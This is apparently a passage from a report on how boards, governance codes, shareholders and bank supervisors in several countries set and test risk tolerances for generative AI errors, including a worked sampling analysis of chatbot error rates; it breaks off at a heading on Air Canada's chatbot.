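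Formal board papers became even more important in March 2025, when Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records. Section 220 of its corporation law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and they often do so before suing. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails as well as board papers. The amended law lists the records shareholders can normally see, including board and committee minutes, materials given to directors in connection with their actions, and annual financial statements. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get records not on the list, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

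Under the earlier rules, shareholders could obtain a great deal of material. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* reports that Regions, a US bank, handed over nearly 20,000 pages after a demand in 2022, and that the Court of Chancery later let an oversight claim against its directors proceed. Under the new rules, an engineer's emails about a failing chatbot would probably stay private unless a shareholder suit survived a motion to dismiss, after which the plaintiffs could request them in discovery.

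The changes have not closed off such suits. The UnitedHealth investors made all their demands after the amendment and still obtained internal board records. Citing a 2020 Delaware decision, they also ask the court to infer that any helpful information the company did not produce or list as privileged does not exist. If courts accept that inference, a pump maker whose minutes never mention the dosing assistant would struggle to argue that directors discussed it informally.

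### Whether a written tolerance helps or exposes directors

A written risk tolerance helps directors rebut the claim that they had no oversight system. It shows that they considered the risk, and if they set the tolerance after reading test results and hearing from people who understood them, a court should respect the choice as a business judgment. A rule for reporting results against the tolerance is just as useful, since a tolerance that nobody measures results against would hardly count as a system.

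The danger begins when the company exceeds the limit its board set. Suppose the pump maker's board will accept at most one unsafe answer in 10,000, and three reports in a row show five. As in a securities fraud suit, those reports would help shareholders prove what the directors knew, which is otherwise the hardest part of their case. The list of records shareholders can inspect includes the minutes, and probably the reports too if the board acted on them. If the board received the reports only for information, the company could argue that they are not on the list. That argument would be awkward because it amounts to saying that the directors saw the figures and did nothing.

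Exceeding a tolerance is not itself illegal. A company may set a stricter standard than the law does, and the reasoning in the Marriott case suggests that missing a voluntary standard does not show bad faith. Shareholders would need to connect the breach to a serious legal or safety problem that the directors consciously ignored. If the retailer misquoted more prices than its tolerance allowed, that would mostly prove that it had lost money. The companies that ASIC found outside their stated appetite for long periods would face a greater risk of liability under Delaware law if the appetite concerned legal compliance.

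A tolerance can also be damaging as soon as the board adopts it. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A board that approved a fixed share of illegal denials of care, or planned to pay the resulting fines out of profits, would have documented its own bad faith. Since any generative model will sometimes produce an unlawful answer, it is safer to treat the tolerance as the level at which the company must act, and to correct individual errors below that level as well.

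Written tolerances probably protect directors where AI could injure people or break the law, provided that someone responds to breaches, though no court has yet tested this with an AI tolerance. Some lawyers may still conclude that it is better to keep error rates from the board. That could work for commercial risks, where the duty requires little, but it is a poor strategy for the pump maker, whose directors could be liable because no safety information reached them.

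A board can respond to a breach without shutting the system down. It might suspend one feature, add human review or raise the ceiling because the original figure was unrealistic. Raising the ceiling after studying the harm is a new business decision with its own legal protection. A board that raised it after every breach, with no explanation in the minutes, would find that protection much harder to claim.

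## Governance codes and shareholder pressure on AI oversight

Governance codes are recommendations on how boards should work, such as how many directors should be independent and how the board should handle risk. They are meant to improve a board's oversight before something goes wrong, whereas courts examine it afterwards. Codes generally leave enforcement to shareholders, who can vote against directors if they dislike what a company reports. The UK and South Africa both have new risk requirements for financial years beginning in 2026, but only South Africa's code mentions AI.

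### How comply or explain works

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and sets governance standards in the UK, maintains a code that dates back to 1992. The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) contains broad principles and more specific provisions. Stock market rules require companies in the main listing categories to report how they have applied the principles. They can depart from a provision if they give their reasons. For example, the Code says a chair should not stay for more than nine years after joining the board, so a company that keeps its chair for a tenth year has to tell shareholders why. The FRC says a good explanation also covers the risks of departing from the provision, what the company is doing about them and when it expects to comply.

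The FRC reviews a sample of 100 annual reports each year but leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is good enough. Investors can object when directors of these companies stand for re-election each year. If at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation on any resolution, the company should, under the Code, consult shareholders and publish an update within six months.

Risk appetite comes under the principles, so a company cannot avoid it by explaining why it has not complied. Principle O makes the board responsible for deciding which principal risks the company will take, and to what extent. The company must show shareholders how it applied this principle, but it does not have to publish its risk appetite or any measurable tolerance. The Code also does not list particular risks for boards to consider, because the FRC thinks directors should judge that. If the online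 retailer with the refund assistant were listed in London, its directors would have to decide for themselves whether the assistant was a principal risk.

### Provision 29 and AI controls

The main change in the 2024 Code is to Provision 29, which covers controls, a company's safeguards for preventing or catching problems. Boards already had to review their controls every year and report on the review. They must now also declare whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, the last day of the financial year. Material controls include those over finance, operations, reporting and legal compliance. If one was not working on that date, the board must describe the failure and what the company is doing about it.

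The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027. A company whose financial year ends on December 31, 2026 will have to assess its controls as of that date.

Each board decides which controls are material. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* estimates that most companies have identified between 30 and 50, and some financial companies more. The FRC does not expect companies to list these controls or describe the tests, and it has not prescribed wording for the declaration. Boards also decide whether to have anyone outside the company check the controls. An investor could therefore read that every material control was effective without learning whether any of them applied to AI.

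The FRC has named AI as a possible subject for material controls but does not require any company to treat it as one. The accounting firm RSM UK's *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code* repeats the FRC's examples, which include controls over new technologies such as AI. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), last updated on December 2, 2026, is voluntary and does not define a material control. Its suggested questions for directors include whether they are aware of emerging technologies, including AI, that the company uses, but that question does not cover how often the AI is wrong.

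Provision 29 could still make a difference at the retailer. If the board counts the ceiling on the assistant's errors as a material control, it needs evidence that someone measures the errors and that the shutdown above the ceiling works. Perhaps nobody has asked for that evidence before. However, the declaration does not show whether the ceiling is sensible. A mechanism that reliably stops the assistant at a 10% error rate could be effective in doing what the board intended, even if most customers would consider 10% far too high. The FRC suggests that boards consider whether controls manage the underlying risk, but boards still choose how much risk to accept.

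Another weakness is that the declaration covers only a single date. If the shutdown failed in March and the company repaired it by November, the FRC would not expect the annual report to mention the failure unless it had already become public. A cyber security edition of the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* adds that the declaration does not cover the period after the balance sheet date or guarantee that a risk has gone. This is reasonable for cyber attacks, which no board can rule out, but it leaves investors with somewhat outdated information about a rented AI model. A supplier could replace the model in January, two months before shareholders read that the controls on it worked in December.

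The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 12, 2026) reports that 95 of the 100 companies reviewed mentioned AI in their annual reports, up from 86 a year earlier, but only 68 considered it within their risk frameworks. The FRC takes these figures as a sign that boards are increasingly overseeing AI risk, though a company can mention AI in its annual report without its board doing much about it. The review also criticises companies for reporting what their boards reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

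### What King V asks of South African boards

South Africa's code, King V, addresses AI more directly. The Institute of Directors in South Africa (IoDSA) and the King Committee published it on October 31, 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025). It replaces King IV for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026.

The IoDSA's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) uses an "apply and explain" system. An organisation that adopts the code must apply all 13 principles but can omit or modify the recommended practices under each one if it explains why. This is fairly similar to the British system. King V also requires the board to judge whether its governance has produced good outcomes, since following every practice is not enough to show that a company is well run.

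Paragraph 93 recommends that the board ensure the organisation decides which risks to take and keeps its exposure in line with its "risk appetite and tolerance levels". Paragraph 109 applies the same idea to emerging technologies. It also recommends that the board oversee AI so that someone is clearly accountable for what the organisation's AI systems do and people can supervise and override them to a degree that matches the risk.

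The override is the closest thing to a deployment limit in either code. Under paragraph 109, the retailer should have some way for an employee to stop or reverse a refund, and a system that could injure someone should have stronger safeguards. But the code does not specify when anyone must use the override. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds an hour without reading them would formally meet the requirement but do little to prevent errors. In JSE Magazine's *Critical point*, the AI consultant Johan Steyn worries that boards will quietly use AI to oversee AI, which would also make human oversight largely nominal.

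Companies report on all this through a standard form that they must publish on their websites. The IoDSA's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025) requires the board to state whether it is satisfied that accountability for AI is clear and that the override mechanisms are adequate. The board must also list by number any recommended practice it has not adopted and describe what it does instead. The framework does not cover the risk appetite, the tolerance levels or how often anyone overrode a system.

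| | UK Code 2024 | King V |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI | Only in the voluntary guidance | Yes |
| Asks for a risk appetite | Yes | Yes, with tolerance levels |
| Asks for its publication | No | No |
| Asks for a deployment limit | No | In part: human oversight and override |
| What the board reports | Whether material controls were effective at year-end | Whether it is satisfied with accountability and override |

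King V is a voluntary code, so it cannot by itself create a legal duty for boards to oversee AI. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) states that no South African law expressly requires this oversight, although existing laws and governance standards do so indirectly. That description is more accurate than Molebale's (2026) in *Why AI is a boardroom liability under the new King V framework*, which calls AI oversight a direct fiduciary duty under the code. The duty comes from the Companies Act and the common law. Section 76 of the Act requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and they risk personal liability under section 77 if they fail (Davison, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). South African courts have cited earlier King codes when judging directors' conduct, so a board that ignored paragraph 109 might find it harder to show that it had been careful. The Johannesburg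 Stock Exchange has also long required listed companies to report against the King codes. However, King V gives no outside body the power to order a company to change an AI system, whereas bank supervisors can press a bank to do so.

### Whether explanations change behaviour

Supporters of comply or explain argue that a board will think harder about an unusual arrangement if it has to justify it in public. Explanations in the UK improved for a time. In 2023 the FRC found departures with no proper explanation and reports full of boilerplate (FM magazine's *UK FRC*). Two years later it called the explanations "clear, meaningful and context-specific" (ICAEW's *Governance reporting*, 2025), and many companies described their safeguards and how long a departure would last (GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*). In the FRC's 2026 sample,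 39 of the 100 companies used the flexibility to depart from at least one provision, compared with 25 the year before, although some of the increase could be due to chance because the FRC draws a new sample each year.

These figures show that companies can explain themselves well, but not necessarily that they have changed what they do. The stronger evidence of a change in behaviour is that 92 of the 100 companies reported preparing for Provision 29 before they had to declare anything. Some of that work must have involved deciding which controls matter and who tests them. The IoDSA, which publishes King V, hopes for a similar effect. Its head, Parmi Natesan, told JSE Magazine that it is too early to judge the code's impact, but that the first result may be more consistent and comparable reporting. She also expects King V to make boards more accountable and strengthen AI governance, though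 her institute has an interest in the code's success.

The argument that codes produce standard wording is at least as strong for AI. Forvis Mazars' *Provision 29* reports that only 40% of companies in the FRC's 2025 review gave meaningful detail about what their review of controls had covered or who had carried it out. In 2026, the FRC again called the quality of explanations inconsistent. Companies have good reason to copy one another's declarations under Provision 29, just as US companies copy AI risk factors. King V's form could have the same problem, because a board can answer most of it by writing that it is satisfied.

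Explanations seem to work best where a code sets a clear default, such as the nine-year limit on chairs, because readers can easily see when a company has departed from it and ask why. The most common departures the FRC found in 2026 concerned chairs and annual board reviews. The UK Code has no comparable rule for AI, so a company that has set no error tolerance for its chatbot has nothing to explain. King V is better here because a company whose AI cannot be overridden should list paragraph 109 as an exception and describe its alternative. However, the paragraph is broad enough that many boards will probably decide they comply.

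The FRC could apply the same method to AI tolerances by recommending that boards set a measurable limit for their most important AI systems or explain why they have not. A drug company that uses AI only to summarise meetings could explain in a sentence that it doesn't need one. The FRC would probably resist because it is reluctant to single out particular risks. The danger of boards setting limits that are easy to meet would also be as great as under a US disclosure rule.

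### The policies of proxy advisers and a large fund

Both codes rely on shareholders to read the reports and object to weak ones. That is difficult for a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies, so many funds pay proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote.

Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its US voting guidelines for 2025. It expects companies that develop or use AI to have suitable internal rules and board oversight, but it generally does not recommend votes against directors over AI unless poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. ISS can recommend votes against directors for any material failure of risk oversight, which could include one involving AI. Both policies put little pressure on a board that has set no risk tolerance for AI but has not yet had a serious AI failure.

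This restraint is understandable, because an outside adviser cannot judge whether a 2% error rate is too high for a particular chatbot. The advisers' influence may also be declining. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that, from 2027, it would stop offering recommendations based on a single house policy and instead help clients vote according to their own views.

Some large funds have already published such views. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In 2023 it published its expectations of companies on AI, which include board responsibility for how the company uses it, openness about how systems work, and strong risk management with human oversight. These expectations resemble King V's and also set no error threshold. But the fund can vote its shares based on them, and it usually publishes how it will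 vote five days before a meeting, so other shareholders have time to take notice.

In February 2024, Apple shareholders voted on a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, asking the company to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. Apple's board objected that the report could reveal its strategy. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the proposal, which received 37.5% of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix that year received 43%.

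### Shareholder proposals on AI in 2025 and 2026

In the US, a shareholder who has held $2,000 of stock for three years can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins a majority, though directors may then lose votes the following year.

In the 2025 season, the proposal that dealt most directly with board oversight was a call for Berkshire Hathaway to make independent directors responsible for overseeing AI risks. The board opposed it, arguing that Berkshire leaves its subsidiaries to run their businesses and manage their own risks. Shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2025, along with six others. It had very little chance of passing because Warren Buffett, who then led the company, controlled about 30% of the votes. The board's argument has some merit, since a railway and an insurer need different limits on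 AI, but it is unclear who would notice if both relied on the same faulty model.

At Microsoft's shareholder meeting in December 2024, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a report on the risks of using outside data improperly to develop AI. The board replied that the company already published enough about its approach to responsible AI. More than a third of the votes supported the proposal. Under the UK Code, a vote of that size against the board's recommendation would have started the process of consulting shareholders and publishing an update. US law has no such rule, although Glass Lewis expects boards to respond when a proposal gets more than 30% of the vote. Microsoft published another report on responsible AI in 2025, but it had started the series before the vote, so the proposal probably was not the reason.

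Microsoft faced a different AI proposal in December 2025, early in the 2026 season. Investors asked it to report on how well it prevented customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. They had filed the proposal that summer, amid reports about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. The board opposed it and shareholders voted it down. Microsoft had already cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

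Microsoft's management announced that decision after its own review, and the decision enforced existing terms of service that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The shareholders' proposal may have added pressure, but the newspaper's investigation and employee protests are more likely explanations. The limit also concerned how a customer used the technology, and would not have helped anyone who received a wrong answer from it.

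Shareholders may find it harder to get proposals on AI oversight onto the ballot. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could exclude a proposal, and often included it if the staff disagreed. In November 2025 the SEC announced that its staff would not respond to most of these requests during the 2026 proxy season. A company could therefore exclude a proposal on its own legal judgement, and the shareholder would have to decide whether to challenge it in court. Few small shareholders can afford to sue a company like Microsoft over an AI report, though large funds can still vote against its directors.

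## Banks whose supervisors expect boards to address AI risk

Unlike readers of a governance report, bank supervisors can ask for internal papers, question directors and press a bank to change an AI system before anyone has lost money. Singapore and Canada have issued guidance for banks that covers generative AI. The United States replaced its older guidance on models in April 2026 and left generative AI out of the new version.

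### Why banks already had written risk appetites

Banks borrow most of the money they lend. If a bank funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and other debt and $8 from shareholders, an 8% loss on the loans wipes out the shareholders' money. Depositors, other lenders or a public insurance fund bear any loss beyond that, while shareholders keep the profits if the risks pay off. Supervisors therefore want to know how much risk the board has agreed to take.

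After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors began to ask banks to put their risk appetite in writing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles in 2013 under which a bank's board approves a written risk appetite statement and managers turn it into limits for each business. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, set a similar expectation for the largest of them. This history explains why financial companies in EY's survey of directors were much more likely than others to have a documented risk appetite.

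Risk appetite statements work best for risks that a bank can measure in money. A bank with a cap on loans to property developers knows how much it has lent them and can refuse new applications when it reaches the cap. But it has no running total of its chatbot's wrong answers, and finds out about them only if customers complain or someone checks a sample.

### What Singapore expects of boards

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026, after a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider the breach when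 it assesses how risky an institution is.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, which includes setting a clear risk appetite (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Its principles-based approach leaves institutions to work out how best to meet these expectations. A bank in Singapore therefore needs to set a risk appetite for AI, but it chooses its own tolerance for wrong answers.

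MAS addresses the board and senior management together, which makes it less clear who inside the bank should choose the risk appetite. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia, complained that the draft described the board's duties in too much detail. It wanted boards to set the tone, strategy and risk appetite frameworks, and to leave implementation and daily oversight to board committees and management.

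That division of labour is reasonable for most decisions, since directors cannot review every AI system. It is harder to decide who should set a tolerance. A ceiling of 0.5% on wrong answers determines how many customers the bank is prepared to mislead, even though it looks like a technical detail. If the board approves only a statement that the bank has a "low appetite" for misleading customers, it leaves the more important decision to whoever sets the ceiling.

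MAS had also proposed that institutions with material AI risk set up a dedicated committee drawn from several departments. ASIFMA's members objected that most of them already had committees that could do this work. Commissioner Peirce made much the same objection to an AI disclosure rule in the US. The objection is stronger against MAS's proposal because MAS's examiners can ask what the existing committee reviewed.

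Institutions should meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk systems from October 7, 2027, but have until October 7, 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls and staff capabilities. MAS's draft had proposed a 12-month transition, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. Under the new timetable, a bank could spend a year with an approved appetite for AI risk before MAS expects the full testing and monitoring that would show whether the bank was keeping to it.

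### From a list of AI uses to controls on each one

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes how the November 2025 draft connected the board's oversight to individual systems. Under the draft, a bank identifies where it uses AI and keeps an up-to-date inventory. It then rates each use on at least impact, complexity and reliance (how far the bank depends on the AI's output). It rates each use both without and with controls to see how much risk remains. Riskier uses get stricter controls. Software that only follows fixed rules, such as a loan calculator, does not count as AI.

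Suppose a bank rents a language model and uses it both to draft emails that an employee checks before sending and to run a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees and mortgages. The model is equally complex in both uses, but the bank relies on the chatbot more because nobody checks its answers before customers see them. Having a person check those answers first would lower the chatbot's remaining risk.

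ASIFMA objected to using complexity as a main driver of the rating, because harm depends on how a firm uses a model. This is partly right, since even a simple model can do serious damage if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. But complexity also affects how well a bank can predict a system's mistakes before launch, and unpredictable mistakes are the main difficulty with generative AI. It seems better to keep complexity in the rating but give it less weight than impact.

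ASIFMA warned that recording every attribute of every AI use in the inventory would be a heavy burden and might discourage firms from adopting new tools. It also asked whether several agents running on one underlying system would each need an entry. It suggested a full entry for higher-risk uses and a short one for the rest.

Even the short entry should name the supplier's model, so the board can see which departments depend on the same one. In its draft, MAS also asked institutions to review their combined AI risks periodically. These reviews would partly address Power's criticism of controls designed unit by unit.

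The draft listed twelve areas of control, including testing in proportion to the risk and an independent review, both before launch. After launch, banks would monitor the AI, including any from suppliers, and manage changes to it. High-risk uses would also need contingency plans. MAS had already encouraged independent validation or peer review before deployment, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*.

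The MAS proposal closest to a deployment limit was that institutions have clear controls for decommissioning AI that they no longer need or that exceeds their risk tolerance. A bank that followed this could not just report a breach to a committee every quarter and leave the system running. But a bank with a high tolerance would rarely have to withdraw anything, so the examiner would have to challenge the tolerance level as well as the decommissioning procedure.

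ASIFMA had asked MAS to focus on AI that a firm buys directly and to exclude AI that suppliers use to deliver other services. MAS apparently did not adopt that exclusion. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), the final guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI used in services delivered to them, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A bank is therefore accountable for the errors of a chatbot that its outsourced call centre uses.

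Firms may need further guidance on AI agents. ASIFMA thought the draft still relied on assumptions from older machine learning, and Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what more would be useful. In the meantime, firms have a handbook written by MindForge, an industry consortium. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes it as a companion to the guidelines. Digital Policy Alert reports that the consortium had 24 members, including banks and insurers, so the handbook should be practical, but it is advice from the firms that MAS supervises.

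### Canada and the United States

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. Unlike Singapore's separate AI guidelines, E-23 covers models in general. Its definition of a model includes any method that processes data to generate results, including AI and machine learning, and those results can be text or numbers. Institutions keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk and manage the model from design to retirement. These steps are much the same as Singapore's, and both supervisors let institutions set their own risk tolerance.

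Both countries borrowed a good deal from the United States. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. They issued it because banks increasingly depended on models for lending, pricing and measuring risk. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers test each one. Directors were to ensure that model risk stayed within their tolerance.

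SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Credit scoring fits that definition, but a chatbot's explanation of a mortgage fee is not a quantitative estimate in the ordinary sense, so banks could disagree about whether the guidance covered it. A cautious bank could still inventory and test its chatbots as it does its models.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it supersedes SR 11-7. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's handbook on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

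The replacement guidance applies to other AI models but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*). It is also softer, as the FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026).

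| | Singapore | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | AI risk management, October 2026 | Guideline E-23, September 2025 | Revised model guidance, April 2026 |
| Takes effect | October 2027 and October 2028 | May 2027 | April 2026 |
| Mainly for | All financial institutions | Federally regulated financial institutions | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Included | Included | Excluded |
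| Maximum error rate | Institution decides | Institution decides | None for generative AI |

Despite this exclusion, American banks' use of generative and agentic AI remains subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. As of July 2026, the agencies were still planning to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

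Large US banks now have detailed federal guidance on testing a conventional fraud score, but none on testing an assistant that tells millions of customers what they owe. Directors can still ask for an inventory and an error rate, though the model guidance doesn't call for either. This gap is hard to defend as a permanent arrangement, but the agencies have some reason to wait. Guidance written for models that estimate default rates might fit a chatbot badly, and they would probably have to rewrite it soon.

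The difference also matters to international banks. Under the Singapore draft, local branches and subsidiaries of foreign institutions could use their parents' AI frameworks. If an American parent limited its framework to the models covered by the new US guidance, its Singapore branch would have to write its own rules for generative AI or persuade the parent to extend the framework.

### What British and Australian supervisors have found

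The UK comes closest to asking boards for limits on the use of models. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has expected boards to set an appetite for model risk if their bank has approval to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. It suggests that the appetite include, for example, limits on how the bank uses models and on exceptions to the bank's rules. A bank that treats a chatbot as a model would have reason to write down which questions the chatbot may answer.

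The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% were already using AI. Although 84% had made someone accountable for their approach to AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because it came from a supplier. These answers were self-reported, so the firms' actual understanding may be lower. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance.

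In Australia, ASIC examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, insurers and other licensed firms for a review published in October 2024. Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. About 30% of the uses involved models from third parties. The more advanced firms had explicitly included AI in their risk appetite statements and reported on it to the board, while others were adopting AI faster than they were updating their governance. ASIC looked at actual uses as well as policies, so its review is more informative than the British survey. But few of the uses in operation were generative, and ASIC did not establish how often boards had stopped a use of AI.

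### Testing a chatbot against a limit

When a supervisor or director asks whether an AI system is within its tolerance, the answer may sound more certain than it is. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles one million conversations a year, and the board's risk committee decides that no more than 0.5%, or 5,000, may contain a materially wrong answer, such as one that leads a customer to pay an avoidable fee. Reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 conversations and find two with materially wrong answers.

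The observed rate of 0.2% is well under the limit, but the sample is too small to show that the limit is met. If the true rate were exactly 0.5%, reviewers would find five errors on average, but by luck they would find two or fewer about 12% of the time. The usual standard allows no more than a 5% chance of such a result.

If the chatbot's true error rate were about 0.63%, the chance of finding two or fewer errors in 1,000 conversations would be 5%. That rate is the one-sided 95% upper bound and corresponds to about 6,300 bad conversations a year, so the bank could still be well over its limit.

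Finding no material errors in 600 conversations would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 0.5%. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 600 conversations would be 0.995^600, or about 4.9%. A bank that finds two errors can still meet this standard, but it needs a sample of about 1,260.

The committee also has to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive, which is quite likely with a sample of 1,000:

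| Errors found in 1,000 conversations | What the test shows, at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The true rate is below 0.5% |
| 2 to 9 | Neither |
| 10 or more | The true rate is above 0.5% |

If the bank must show that the chatbot meets the limit before launching it, two errors are enough to delay the launch. If the chatbot can keep running until a test shows that it has exceeded the limit, reviewers must find ten errors, an observed rate of 1%. The same 0.5% tolerance can therefore be strict or lenient depending on which rule applies, and that rule may be in a technical appendix that directors don't read. It would make sense to require proof before launch and to restrict the chatbot afterwards if reviewers find fewer than ten errors but enough to raise concern.

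With a larger sample, fewer good chatbots fail the test. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass the test of 1,000 conversations only about 41% of the time. In a sample of 4,000, the bank could find up to 12 errors and still show that the chatbot met the limit, so the same chatbot would pass about 94% of the time. Checking 4,000 conversations is tedious, but they are only 0.4% of the year's total.

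The bank should fix the sample size in advance and count every test. If it kept drawing new samples of 600 until one had no errors, a chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they catch only 80% of the material ones, the upper bound in the original test rises from 0.63% to about 0.79%.

The average error rate can be acceptable even if one group of customers gets too many wrong answers. Suppose that 100,000 of the conversations are about mortgages and 3% of those go wrong, while the rate for the other 900,000 is 0.1%. The total is 3,900 bad conversations, within the 5,000 allowed, but one mortgage customer in 33 has received a materially wrong answer. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 mortgage conversations. The bank would do better to set a separate tolerance for mortgages and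 sample them separately, or to have employees answer those questions. A low error rate also would not show whether a bot can replace staff, which Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot failed to do.

### When the supplier updates the model

These results apply only to the version of the chatbot the reviewers tested. Once the supplier updates the underlying model, the old sample cannot show whether the true error rate has changed.

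Routine monitoring can take a long time to reveal the difference. Suppose an update raises the true rate of materially wrong answers from 0.2% to 1%. The chatbot handles about 19,000 conversations a week, so the number with such an answer rises from about 38 to 192. If reviewers check 100 conversations a week, they will find one error a week on average, which is unlikely to cause alarm. After ten weeks they will have checked 1,000 conversations, with only about a 54% chance of having found the ten errors needed to prove a breach. By then roughly 1,900 customers will have had a materially wrong answer.

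Mixing old and new results lengthens the delay. Two weeks after the update, a rolling sample of the last 1,000 conversations would contain 800 from the old version. The expected number of errors in that sample would be between three and four, well inside the inconclusive range. The count should restart from zero on the day the model changes.

A safer method is to test the new version before customers use it, with the same sample size and pass mark as the original launch. The bank can run it on stored questions while the old version continues to answer customers, then move a small share of conversations to it first. This requires a contract in which the supplier agrees to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for testing. Suppliers do not always do so, as Google's abrupt retirement of Gemini 3.5 Flash showed. A bank without such a contract needs another fallback,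 such as sending high-risk questions to employees until the new version passes.

MAS's draft covered this situation under both change management and third-party AI. An examiner could reasonably ask a bank for the dates of the last update and the last test. If the update came later, the bank does not know whether it is within its tolerance.

### What JPMorgan Chase and DBS publish

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, and DBS, the largest in Singapore, both tell investors a fair amount about how they govern risk. According to JPMorgan's annual report for 2024, senior management sets the bank's risk appetite and the board's risk committee approves it. The bank ranks its models by complexity, associated exposure and how much it relies on them, criteria very close to the three dimensions in the Singapore draft. A separate model risk team reviews new models and material changes before use, although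 the bank can grant exceptions.

DBS's board also sets the bank's risk appetite, which managers put into practice through thresholds, policies and controls. The bank discloses more than JPMorgan about its principles for AI. It checks whether a proposed use of data is purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable, a test it calls PURE. It also estimates that AI and data analytics produced S$750 million of economic value in 2024, about twice as much as the year before.

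| | JPMorgan Chase | DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the overall risk appetite | Board risk committee | Board |
| How it screens models or AI | Ranking, then independent review | PURE principles |
| Published value of AI and data analytics, 2024 | No comparable single figure | S$750 million |
| Published tolerance for wrong AI answers | None found | None found |

JPMorgan's description is more useful for judging whether a limit could exist, because it identifies a team that can delay a model's launch. DBS's principles are easier for a customer to understand, but they don't set an acceptable error rate, and two employees could disagree about whether a use is "unsurprising". Neither bank's published overall risk appetite includes a separate statement for generative AI.

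Neither bank publicly discloses more than this, so an investor cannot see how either one rated a particular chatbot, what error rate it accepted, or whether anyone retested the chatbot after a supplier's update. JPMorgan discloses that it can start using a model before the review is finished, but not how many of its AI systems it has started using that way.

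## Listed companies whose generative AI failed in use

When an AI system fails in public, outsiders often learn more about how the company controlled it than they could from its annual reports. Air Canada, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Swedish payments company Klarna and Amazon have all had such failures. Only Amazon's record allows a proper comparison of what investors read before and after the failure, and Air Canada's chatbot may not have been generative. At all four companies, the known changes came after the harm, and the board's part in them is unknown.

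### Air Canada's chatbot

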